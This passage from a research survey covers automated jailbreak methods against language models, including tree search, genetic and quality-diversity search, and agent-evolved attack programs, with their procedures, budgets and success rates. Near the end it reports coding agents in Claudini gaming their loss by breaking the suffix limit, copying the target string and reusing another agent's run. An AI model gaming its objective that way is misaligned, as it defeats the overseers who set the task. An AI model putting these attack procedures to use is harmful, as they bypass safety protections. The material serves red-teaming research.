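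TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) adds branching to make the prompts more varied, and pruning to remove the off-topic ones. An evaluator model checks whether prompts are on topic and rates the target's replies. Each round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For each prompt kept from the previous round, the attacker writes *b* variants, using the record of earlier attempts on that branch.
2. **Prune by topic.** The evaluator compares each variant with the original request, and the program deletes those that ask for something else.
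3. **Query and score.** The program sends the remaining variants to the target, and the evaluator rates each reply from 1 to 10. A rating of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. **Prune by score.** The program keeps the *w* variants with the highest ratings and deletes the rest.

The search stops after *d* rounds if it has found no jailbreak. Mehrotra and colleagues set *b* to 4 and both *w* and *d* to 10, and used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator.

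In a small example, the goal is again the dummy password, *b* is 3 and *w* is 2. The attacker writes three variants, and the program deletes one that has drifted into general questions about security. The other two score 2 and 5, and both stay. In the next round, the attacker writes three variants of each, and the program deletes two of the six as off-topic. The remaining four score 1, 3, 6 and 7, and the program keeps the two best. If both descend from the prompt that scored 5, the other branch ends. The program has now sent six queries, and would have sent nine without the topic check.

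*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, a 2026 successor discussed below, describes this procedure as a beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. If *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of prompts kept after round *t*, and *V(S<sub>t</sub>)* is the set of all their new variants, then

$$S_{t+1} = \operatorname{Top}_{w}\{P' \in V(S_t) : P' \text{ is on topic}\}$$

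where Top<sub>*w*</sub> selects the *w* prompts whose replies score highest.

TAP becomes a single stream of PAIR when *b* = 1 and there is no pruning, because each round then produces one new prompt from the last. Unlike GPTFuzzer, which can return to any template in its tree, TAP moves down one level at a time, never returns to a deleted branch, and builds a new tree for each request.

### The query budget

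With the standard settings, the first round sends at most 4 prompts and the second at most 16. The program then keeps only ten, so each of the remaining eight rounds sends at most 40:

$$4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340$$

Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser bound of *w* × *b* × *d* = 400 queries, which treats every round as if it started with ten prompts. Without pruning, ten rounds could take about 1.4 million queries.

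TAP averaged fewer than 30 queries per request on most of the models tested. Many searches succeed early, and the first two rounds together use at most 20 queries. The topic check also saves many queries in searches that fail. On Llama 2, TAP failed on 48 of 50 requests but still averaged only 66 queries, so a failed search must have used about 70 queries or fewer on average, out of a possible 340.

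### Results beside PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. They measured success both by whether GPT-4 rated a reply 10 and by labelling the replies by hand. The average number of queries includes requests on which the attack failed.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4's rating | TAP, by hand | TAP, queries | PAIR, GPT-4's rating | PAIR, by hand | PAIR, queries |
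|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 84% | 11.8 | 94% | 82% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 80% | 23.1 | 56% | 68% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 28.8 | 60% | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 22.5 | 44% | 58% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 16.2 | 78% | 62% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 70% | 16.2 | 86% | 62% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 76% | 12.4 | 81% | 62% | 11.3 |
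| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 116.2 | 24% | 22% | 55.0 |

These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies have since retired the commercial models. TAP had the higher success rate on every model by both measures, usually with fewer queries. The results were similar on 123 new requests that the researchers generated after their first experiments to check that they had not tuned the method to the original 50. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 89% of the new requests and PAIR on 60%.

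PAIR's limit was evidently 60 queries per request, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2, where it never succeeded. TAP could send more than five times as many. This difference matters most for Claude 3 Opus, where TAP's success rate was two and a half times PAIR's but it also sent twice as many queries. On the GPT models, TAP did better with fewer queries on average, though it could still send more on the hardest requests.

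On Llama 2, GCG reached 54% using white-box access and about 256,000 queries, while TAP reached 4%. TAP's figure can't be compared with GPTFuzzer's results on the same model because the two studies used different requests, judges and budgets.

### Filters and transfer

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested both methods on models protected by Llama Guard, which replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. TAP's success rate fell slightly on most models, from 90% to 84% on GPT-4 and from 84% to 80% on GPT-4 Turbo. It fell more on Claude 3 Opus, from 60% to 44%, and on PaLM 2, from 98% to 78%. On GPT-4o it stayed at about 95%, but the average number of queries tripled to 50.

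PAIR's results in this test are harder to interpret. It failed on 48 of 50 requests with Llama 2 after an average of only 15.7 queries, so either it had a smaller budget than before or the average leaves out failures. Its success rate on Claude 3 Opus was 24% without the filter and 48% with it. A filter can't make a model easier to jailbreak, so results on 50 requests must vary a lot between runs.

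The researchers also tested whether prompts that succeeded on one model worked on others. Of the 42 successful TAP prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 31 on Gemini Pro and 6 on Claude 3 Opus. Of PAIR's 22, 18 worked on GPT-4o, 12 on Gemini Pro and 7 on Claude 3 Opus. TAP therefore found more prompts that transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, but PAIR's prompts were about as likely to transfer to GPT-4o and more likely to transfer to Claude 3 Opus. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may solve only the easier requests, which are easy on every model. No prompt from either method worked on Llama 2.

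These transfer rates are probably too high. GPT-4's ratings varied between runs, so the researchers had it judge each reply ten times and counted a success if any of the ten judgments was yes.

### What branching and pruning contribute

To separate the effects of the two additions, Mehrotra and colleagues ran reduced versions of TAP on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
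| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Without the topic check, TAP sent more than twice as many queries and still found fewer jailbreaks. The researchers attribute this to the width limit. The program keeps only ten prompts after each round, so when many are off-topic, it may delete all the on-topic ones. The ratings don't reliably prevent this, because when most replies are refusals with the lowest rating, the program breaks ties arbitrarily and an off-topic prompt is as likely to survive as any other.

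Off-topic prompts in the attacker's conversation also lead to more off-topic prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues found that a prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic if the one before it had been.

The version without branching sends far fewer queries in a single run, so the researchers ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run succeeded. It sent about 1,655 queries in total across 50 requests. It failed on 26 of them, which took 1,040 runs, so the failed runs averaged at most 1.6 queries each. They were probably this short because a run with only one branch ends as soon as the program deletes an off-topic prompt. The result shows that a single chain does badly when the program prunes it. It is weaker evidence of how a long chain would do if the attacker could recover from a bad prompt.

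TAP performed almost the same when GPT-4 gave yes-or-no ratings instead of graded scores, succeeding on 86% of requests with 23.4 queries. In the dummy-password example from the first section, yes-or-no answers could not give the search a direction, but TAP's attacker also received the full text of every reply, which may have been enough to guide it. Giving the attacker shorter instructions without detailed examples also made little difference to the success rate (82%), though TAP then needed 35 queries.

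### The judge, the people and the cost

TAP's success rate depended heavily on the evaluator. Against GPT-4 Turbo, it fell from 84% to 4% when GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly rated failed attempts as jailbreaks, so the program stopped after an average of 4.4 queries. A simple check for refusal phrases did equally badly. Llama Guard, a much smaller model that could rate replies but not check topics, reached 26%.

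GPT-4 also made mistakes. Mehrotra and colleagues put its false-positive rate at 13% and its false-negative rate at zero, so they labelled the replies by hand, following the guidelines published with Wei and colleagues' study of why jailbreaks work. For most models, they put the replies from both methods in one file and hid which method and target had produced each one. For the three newest models, they hid only the method.

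TAP's average lead over PAIR across the nine models was about 20 percentage points when GPT-4 judged the responses and 13 when people did. GPT-4 seems to have overcounted TAP's successes on some models, such as PaLM 2, where TAP's rate fell from 98% to 70% under human labelling. On GPT-4 Turbo, people counted more successes for PAIR than GPT-4 did, 58% against 44%. This seems inconsistent with a false-negative rate of zero for GPT-4, though people may have applied a looser standard than a rating of 10.

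The TAP study used people only as judges, so its results, like GPTFuzzer's, don't show how TAP would compare with a skilled person. PAIR's study included ten popular human-written templates, which had average success rates of 56% on Vicuna and 3% on GPT-4, but nobody adapted these to the target either.

TAP cost less than $3 per request on each of the main commercial models, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. It calls the evaluator up to twice for each variant, once to check the topic and once to rate the reply. These calls probably account for much of the cost. Neither TAP nor PAIR needs specialised hardware if the models are available through commercial APIs.

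In the NeurIPS 2024 version of the TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues noted that the judge might be inaccurate, that results might differ on other kinds of request, and that nobody had measured how often TAP finds truly new jailbreaks. Later systems mostly kept the loop of branching, rating and pruning, but changed what each node in the tree represents.

### Sharing between branches

In TAP, each branch keeps its own record, so a discovery on one branch doesn't help the others. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (2025) introduced GAP, which replaces the tree with a graph so that attack paths can share discoveries. The best version of GAP succeeded on an average of 98.7% of 50 AdvBench requests across the models tested, using 7.1 queries per request, 62.7% fewer than TAP. On GPT-3.5, GAP succeeded on 96% of requests with 10.4 queries each, while TAP succeeded on 78% with 26.3.

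Some of this gain may come from a different attacker model. But a version of GAP that used the same attacker as TAP also did significantly better than TAP, so the graph itself seems to help.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) keeps TAP's beam search but tries to make the prompts more varied. According to a companion paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), a language model first writes a set of personas, each with a biography and a role. The attacker then writes prompts to suit each persona. Mehrotra and colleagues added branching to address the same problem of near-identical openings.

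*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts TAP from jailbreaks to prompt injection against agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. The attacker writes hidden instructions for a particular test scenario instead of rewording a user's request. The goals are harmless stand-ins, such as sending an email to a fictional address or opening a dummy file.

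### Trees of conversations

PAIR and TAP send each prompt to the target in a new conversation. A real attacker can continue the same conversation, and a model that has partly complied may go further on the next turn. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) therefore builds a tree in which each node is an entire conversation.

At every turn, the attacker model writes several possible next messages for each active conversation. A judge rates each reply from 0, for a safe reply or refusal, to 10, for full compliance. The program adds up the ratings over the conversation and keeps the branches with the highest totals:

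$$\Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma(m_i)$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the target's reply at turn *i*, and *γ* is its rating. A branch can therefore survive if the target makes small concessions, even without a full success. Tempest also collects these concessions from all branches and uses them in later messages, so a partial answer on one branch can help another.

On JailbreakBench, with at most five turns, Tempest succeeded on all 100 requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 97 against GPT-4 and 92 against Llama-3.1-70B, using between 44 and 52 queries. Branching raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 41% with one active conversation to 97% with five.

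The comparison with TAP is less clear. Zhou and Arel report 80% for TAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 36% on GPT-4 Turbo, but the second figure comes from HarmBench, a different benchmark with different requests. They credit an AI system with the main intellectual contribution to the work in a footnote.

*LLaVAShield* (2025) extends the idea to conversations that include images, using Monte Carlo tree search as GPTFuzzer does. After adding a new turn, the program continues the conversation for several more turns and uses the last rating as the reward for the whole path. An opening that looks harmless can therefore get a high value if it tends to lead to harmful content later, whereas TAP judges each prompt only by its immediate reply.

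*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to train the attacker. The system, DialTree, explores four messages at each turn of a conversation with a small open model. It removes branches that are malformed or off-topic, then picks at random among the rest if there are too many. Each surviving conversation earns a reward of 1 if a safety classifier finds a jailbreak anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful messages more likely. Because the branches share the same beginning, the program can compare different next messages from the same point.

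The attacker had to write its reasoning and its message in a fixed format, but it gradually lost the ability to do so during reinforcement learning, until over 70% of its outputs were invalid. The researchers suspected that penalties for failed attacks were also discouraging correct formatting, so they exempted the formatting tokens from those penalties.

The trained attacker attacks a new model in one conversation of up to five turns, without a tree. On 200 HarmBench requests, its success rate averaged 81.5% across 12 models, including 71% on Claude Sonnet 4, although it had trained only against a model with one billion parameters. TAP averaged about 22% on the same models.

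| Target | TAP | DialTree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Grok 4 | 22.5% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.5% | 53.5% |

TAP's 20% success rate on GPT-4o is far below the 94% that Mehrotra and colleagues reported. Guo and colleagues used different requests. They also limited the number of attack queries, because a provider might block a persistent attacker. OpenAI may also have changed the model in the meantime. The two figures aren't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

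### Trees of strategies

In TAP's tree, two neighbouring prompts may differ only in wording, and TAP discards the tree when it moves on to the next request. *TreeTeaming* (2026) instead builds a tree of attack strategies for testing models that accept images. The upper levels hold broad ideas and the lower levels more specific ones, so the search can move to a different kind of attack without a long series of rewordings.

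In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) combined a strategy tree with learning across requests. They collected known jailbreaks from public sources and earlier studies and used language models to help sort them into 11 families and 164 specific strategies. The program chooses a family, then a narrower group, and so on down the tree until it reaches one strategy. A separate module turns that strategy into a prompt for the current request, often borrowing wording from a stored example that worked before.

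Each choice in the tree has a preference value, which the program converts into a probability. If the target's reply scores better than usual, the program raises the preference for every choice on the path and lowers it for the alternatives. The last choice, the specific strategy, gets the most credit, and each step further up gets 15% less. These preferences carry over to the next request, so the program learns which strategies work on a given model. This resembles GPTFuzzer's running averages, but TRAP's tree has a fixed set of strategies.

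TRAP had ten queries for each of the 520 AdvBench requests. The other methods kept their original settings, so TAP could send many more. The table shows the share of requests on which each method succeeded, according to TRAP's own evaluator.

| Target | TAP | TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.9% | 94.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.3% | 84.4% |
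| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 78.1% |

The best strategies differed between models. For example, hiding the request in other content ranked first on DeepSeek V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The tree seems to have contributed little. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared a version of TRAP that arranged 36 strategies in a tree with one that kept the same 36 in a flat list. Out of 52 requests, the tree solved one more than the list on four models, four more on Qwen3-235B and two fewer on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The flat version still did far better than TAP had in the main test. Most of TRAP's advantage probably comes from its large stock of jailbreaks that had already worked, which TAP doesn't have. Stored examples helped especially on GPT-4o mini, where they raised the success rate from 23% to 62%.

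The choice of judge also affects the result. TRAP's evaluator supplied both the feedback for learning and the final scores, so over hundreds of requests the program could adapt to whatever that evaluator scored highly. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh rescored replies from two target models with nine automated judges, the ranking of the methods changed and no method came first every time. They also compared the judges with three people who labelled a shared set of replies. The people's majority vote counted 45.8% of the replies as jailbreaks, compared with 32.5% for TRAP's evaluator, 29.2% for TAP's original judge, and 79.2% for a list of refusal phrases.

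## Genetic search: from evolving prompts to evolving attack programs

GPTFuzzer and TAP both follow rules that their developers fixed in advance. TAP rewrites a request many times but does not change its own procedure. The first genetic attacks on language models also had fixed rules, and they evolved one prompt at a time. Later attacks evolve a whole collection of prompts, and in 2026 several research groups had AI agents evolve the code of the attack itself.

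### One prompt at a time

Hand-written jailbreaks read like ordinary prose, but writing them takes human effort. GCG, the gradient-based attack, generates prompts automatically, but they are gibberish that a perplexity filter can easily catch. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to generate readable jailbreaks automatically with a genetic algorithm.

AutoDAN starts from one hand-written DAN-type prompt, which a language model rewrites many times to produce the first population. AutoDAN then evolves the population separately for each harmful request. It stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of common refusals, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

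The fitness of a prompt *J* for a request *Q* is the quantity that GCG minimises, with the sign reversed:

$$S_J = \log p(y^{*} \mid J, Q)$$

As in GCG, *y\** is an opening phrase that agrees to help. This measure can guide a search even while the target refuses every time, because it rises as soon as agreement becomes slightly more likely. The program doesn't need gradients, but it does need the probability that the target assigns to *y\**. Commercial chatbots don't usually reveal this, so Liu and colleagues ran AutoDAN on open models and attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo only with prompts evolved on Llama 2.

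New prompts come from recombination at two levels of the text. At the level of sentences, the program copies the fittest prompts unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. It fills the remaining places by drawing parents at random, with better odds for fitter prompts:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Three prompts with fitness −1, −2 and −3 would have chances of about 67%, 24% and 9% of being selected as parents. Parents swap sentences at several points, and a language model then rewords some of the offspring.

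The program scores each word by averaging the fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages the result with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out sudden changes. If a word appears in prompts with fitness −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, and it scored −1.4 in the last round, its new score is −1.2. The highest-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. Liu and colleagues added this step because swapping whole sentences never tries new wording within a sentence, and a version without it stopped improving.

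AutoDAN was tested on all 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of requests that were actually answered, as judged by a language model.

| Target | Original hand-written prompt | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.9% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Guanaco-7B | 35.4% | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.5% | 43.1% | 65.6% |

AutoDAN did much better than GCG only on Llama 2, which the researchers tested without a system prompt. They report that AutoDAN did poorly when Llama 2 had a strong one. Its clearer advantage was that its prompts read naturally, so a perplexity filter that cut GCG's success on Llama 2 to zero had no effect on AutoDAN's. Its prompts also transferred better to other models. Those evolved on Vicuna worked on 67% of requests to Guanaco, compared with 13% for GCG's suffixes. However, AutoDAN's Vicuna prompts worked on only 6.5% of requests to Llama 2.

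On Llama 2, the hand-written starting prompt and rewriting by a language model together roughly doubled AutoDAN's success rate. A basic genetic algorithm without either reached 28%. Starting from the DAN prompt raised this to 42%, adding rewriting by a language model raised it to 58%, and adding word-level search raised it to 66%. The gain from word-level search was modest, as was the gain from crossover in GPTFuzzer.

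Lapid, Langberg and Sipper also published a genetic attack in 2023, *Open Sesame!*, which needs only black-box access. According to Liu and colleagues, it too tries to make the target begin its reply by agreeing, but it searches over tokens, as GCG does. Later black-box genetic attacks, including the one Nasr and colleagues used against published defences, tend to use a language model to rewrite candidates and a judge's rating as the fitness score.

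### A grid of different prompts

At the end of a run, AutoDAN returns its fittest prompt and discards the rest of the population. That may be enough for an attacker, but a developer has to find as many separate weaknesses as possible, because fixing one leaves the others open. Developers also use attacks as training data, and many versions of one trick mostly teach a model to refuse that trick.

Ordinary genetic search tends to produce this kind of repetition. Fitter prompts leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents, so after enough generations most of the population may descend from one early success. Reinforcement learning also made the questions from Perez and colleagues' question-writing model repetitive.

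Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, avoided this by using quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds. It needs a fitness function *f*, which measures how good a prompt is, and a descriptor *d*, which says what kind of prompt it is. For every kind *z*, the search looks for

$$x_z = \underset{x:\ d(x)=z}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ f(x)$$

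In Rainbow Teaming, the kind is a combination of a risk category and an attack style. The combinations form a grid, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. A small grid with made-up scores might look like this:

| | Role play | Misspellings | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Criminal planning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hate speech | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

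A genetic algorithm that kept the three fittest prompts would keep only the role-play column. In a quality-diversity search, a new prompt competes only with the one already in its cell of the grid. A new fraud prompt with misspellings that scores 0.4 replaces the one that scores 0.1, even though five prompts in other cells score higher.

The real grid had ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each round, the program picks a prompt at random from the grid and chooses a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares the answer with the target's reply to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the less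 safe reply stays in the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare two replies because language models' comparisons match human judgments more often than their scores do. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as judged by GPT-4, and 98% did from Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. These rates aren't comparable with AutoDAN's or TAP's, because the program could write any request within a cell, and some requests draw unsafe replies much more easily than others. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran it on the 100 fixed requests of JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each, and counted a prompt as successful if any of four replies was harmful. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only seven requests by the benchmark's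 classifier and 41 by Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same model to write its prompts, succeeded on one and 11 respectively, although it had twice as many prompts.

Moving prompts between cells helped the search. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse, as did one that mutated prompts only within their own cells. A prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

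It also created a risk that the grid would fill with copies of one successful prompt, since a prompt can fit several categories at once. The filter that compares each prompt with its parent is meant to prevent this. Removing it raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became so repetitive that a standard compression program could shrink the collection to less than a sixth of its size, compared with about a third when the filter was used.

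To test whether the prompts were useful for defence, Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They paired the 1,200 prompts from 12 grids with safe refusals and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The attack success rate on the 300 prompts from the other three grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero, as measured with Llama Guard. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

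The 300 test prompts came from the same program as the training prompts, so the two sets were probably similar. For a harder test, the researchers reran Rainbow Teaming from scratch on the improved model, and 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. This figure is more useful to a developer because a real attacker would also adapt to the new model. Samvelyan and colleagues expect repeated rounds of attack and training to lower it further.

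Quality-diversity search has limits. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeping only one prompt per cell restricts diversity, and judging prompts in pairs takes a lot of computation. The grid also guarantees variety only along its two hand-picked axes, so the search may miss a weakness that none of the ten attack styles exposes.

### Evolving strategies as well as prompts

The grid in Rainbow Teaming stays fixed throughout a search. REPRO, a black-box system from 2026, also evolves prompts, but it can add to its library of strategies, which began with 37 from the research literature. After a failed attempt, REPRO classifies the target's refusal and recommends a way around it. If the library has no suitable strategy, a language model writes one. The library has grown to 58 strategies this way.

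REPRO chooses a strategy based on the strategy's past success, its relevance to the latest refusal, and a bonus for strategies REPRO has seldom tried, similar to the one in GPTFuzzer's selection rule. A small open model, Mistral-7B, writes and combines the prompts. The developers, Alotaibi and Ahmed, compressed it to run on a single consumer graphics card. The search can pursue several goals at once, but the developers used only attack success as a goal in their experiments.

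REPRO succeeded on every request for all 36 target models, with a median of 24 queries per request and a maximum of 5,589. Each search starts with a population of 24 prompts, so the starting population was enough for at least half of the requests, without any evolution. Up to eight of those 24 prompts could be attacks that had worked on earlier requests.

The 100% figure also depends heavily on the judge, another small model called Qwen3-8B, because the program stopped as soon as the judge accepted a reply. The counts in *REPRO* show that Qwen3-8B was more lenient than GPT-4, although Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded the opposite. They had GPT-4 score a sample of 365 replies. Qwen3-8B classed 237 of the replies as successful attacks, and GPT-4 rejected 54 of these, while accepting only six that Qwen3-8B had rejected. With GPT-4 as the judge, many searches would have had to continue, and some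 might have failed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared these results with published figures for PAIR, TAP and other methods, which came from different judges, budgets and model versions. They say this is not a ranking. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both use crossover, and GPTFuzzer uses a language model to combine the prompts. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed list both systems as having no crossover, and describe REPRO's crossover as the first in which a language model combines several attack prompts.

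### Evolving the attack program

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) searches over complete attack programs. In each generation, GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier programs with their success rates and writes several new programs. AgenticRed tries them on a small set of requests, tests the best one in full and adds it to the archive. The programs share a record of failed prompts so that later generations don't repeat them.

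Within six generations, AgenticRed produced a program that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B. The best earlier method tested, Adversarial Reasoning, succeeded on 60%. AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN that builds up its own strategies, succeeded on 36%. On Llama-3-8B, AgenticRed reached 98% and Adversarial Reasoning reached 88%. Yuan and colleagues then scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates how much help a reply gives from 0 to 1. AgenticRed averaged just under 0.6 on both models, which suggests that many of its successes were only partly useful to an attacker. Its average was still several times that of PAIR or TAP.

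The researchers also tried the programs on commercial models without further changes.

| Target | PAIR | X-Teaming | AgenticRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 75.5% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3% | 67.9% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 47.5% | 48% |

X-Teaming was the strongest earlier method on all four models. AgenticRed beat it by a wide margin only on GPT-5.2, and did worse on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The figures for the earlier methods come from another paper, so differences in test conditions could explain some of the gaps.

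Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, replaced the population with a single program. A coding agent, Claude Code, edits one Python file that controls how the system writes prompts, which techniques it combines and which target it attacks. AutoRISE runs the file for five minutes, scores it, and keeps the edit only if the score has gone up. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which targets and keeps notes for later rounds.

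The score deliberately includes more than success:

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t)$$

Here *r* is the success rate, where a majority of three judge models from different companies decides what counts as a success. The variable *d* measures how different the prompts are from one another, *n* is the share of prompts unlike any from the previous three rounds, *c* is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and *t* is the share of target models with at least one success.

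Suppose one version of the program succeeds 80% of the time, with *d* at 0.2 and *n* at 0.1, in half of the categories and on every target. It scores 0.66. Another version succeeds 70% of the time, with *d* at 0.5 and *n* at 0.8, in every category and on every target. It scores 0.75, so the agent would prefer it.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to edit code contributes to attack success. They ran the system for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 with three sets of permissions. The average success rate in the last 13 rounds was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings (such as how often to use each technique), 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it had full control of the code. In the second condition, each new template made the prompts more novel for only a round or two before they began to resemble one another again. The test covered only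 one target, and the researchers don't report repeated runs.

To test the attacks more broadly, the researchers collected successful prompts into two fixed sets of 200. They had evolved the first set against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and the second against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which were harder to attack. On five models not used in the search, the first set succeeded 40% of the time on average and the second 36%, compared with 23% for the best of eight existing collections. On GPT-5.2, one of those five, the rates were only 3% and 8.5%. Models' replies vary, so a successful prompt may also fail the next time. When the researchers retried prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4, only about 29% worked again.

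### Reworking the published attacks

AgenticRed started with two attack systems in its archive, while *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 47. *RedDarwin* turned each published method into a program with a common interface, so that a coding agent running Kimi K3 could read, run and change it. The agent revises one program, combines two, or writes a new one after studying the others. It tests each candidate on 50 AdvBench requests to four models, reads the full record of the test and tries to fix the failures. A candidate joins the archive only if it beats its parent programs or, if it has none, the most similar programs.

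A weak attack may still contain a part that works well in combination, so RedDarwin chooses parents by how well their offspring have done. Each program gets a probability distribution:

$$\theta_i \sim \operatorname{Beta}\Bigl(1 + \sum_c R(c),\ 1 + \sum_c \bigl(1 - R(c)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where *R(c)* is the success rate of each offspring *c*. If a program has two offspring with success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, its distribution is Beta(2.6, 1.4), with an average of 0.65. A program with no offspring has an average of 0.5, but its distribution is much wider. Random draws from these distributions determine the parents, so successful ones come up more often and untested ones still get a chance.

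Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Combining two programs raised the success rate by an average of 10.7 percentage points over the better of the two. Ma and colleagues then froze the collection and tested the best programs on 50 new requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Across seven models, the selected evolved programs succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the selected originals. On the three models the agent had never attacked, the rates were 64.6% and 37.5%.

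In a final test, a coding agent could choose and adapt programs from the collection for each request but could send the target at most ten queries. It succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the first two models, it did better with its first query alone than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and a third method did with all ten. The limit put TAP at a particular disadvantage because it normally uses many more queries. The development phase may also have contributed to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, since it included GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family.

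*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to GCG-style white-box attacks. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with a library of 33 published algorithms and their results. It writes an algorithm that searches for a suffix, rather than writing jailbreaks itself, then runs the algorithm with a fixed amount of computation, examines the loss and tries again.

In one experiment, the agent used a single harmful request to develop algorithms against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 other requests. The best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of them, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm, even though the published algorithms had achieved a lower loss on the original request.

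In the other main experiment, the agent developed algorithms that make a model output random strings of tokens. The researchers chose this task because random strings have no meaning that an algorithm could exploit. They then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. Each attack tried to make the model print "Hacked" instead of following a harmless instruction. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 instructions, although the agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection.

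The strongest earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning. The researchers had used a standard tool to tune 25 published algorithms, with 100 trials for each. Without this tuning, some of the agent's lead could have come from better settings.

The agents also looked for ways to lower the loss without finding a better algorithm. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit and to start each search from the previous best result. GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target string into the input. Another time, it found a Claude run on the same computers and tried to build on Claude's solutions. Panfilov and colleagues stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point. The held-out tests showed that Claude's shortcuts lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones.

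### Invention or recombination

All four systems began with attacks that people had designed. Three of the papers test what happens when the agent has less to start with.

| System | Starting material | Result with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claudini, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 published algorithms | Lowest loss of 2.12 with GCG alone, instead of 0.12 |
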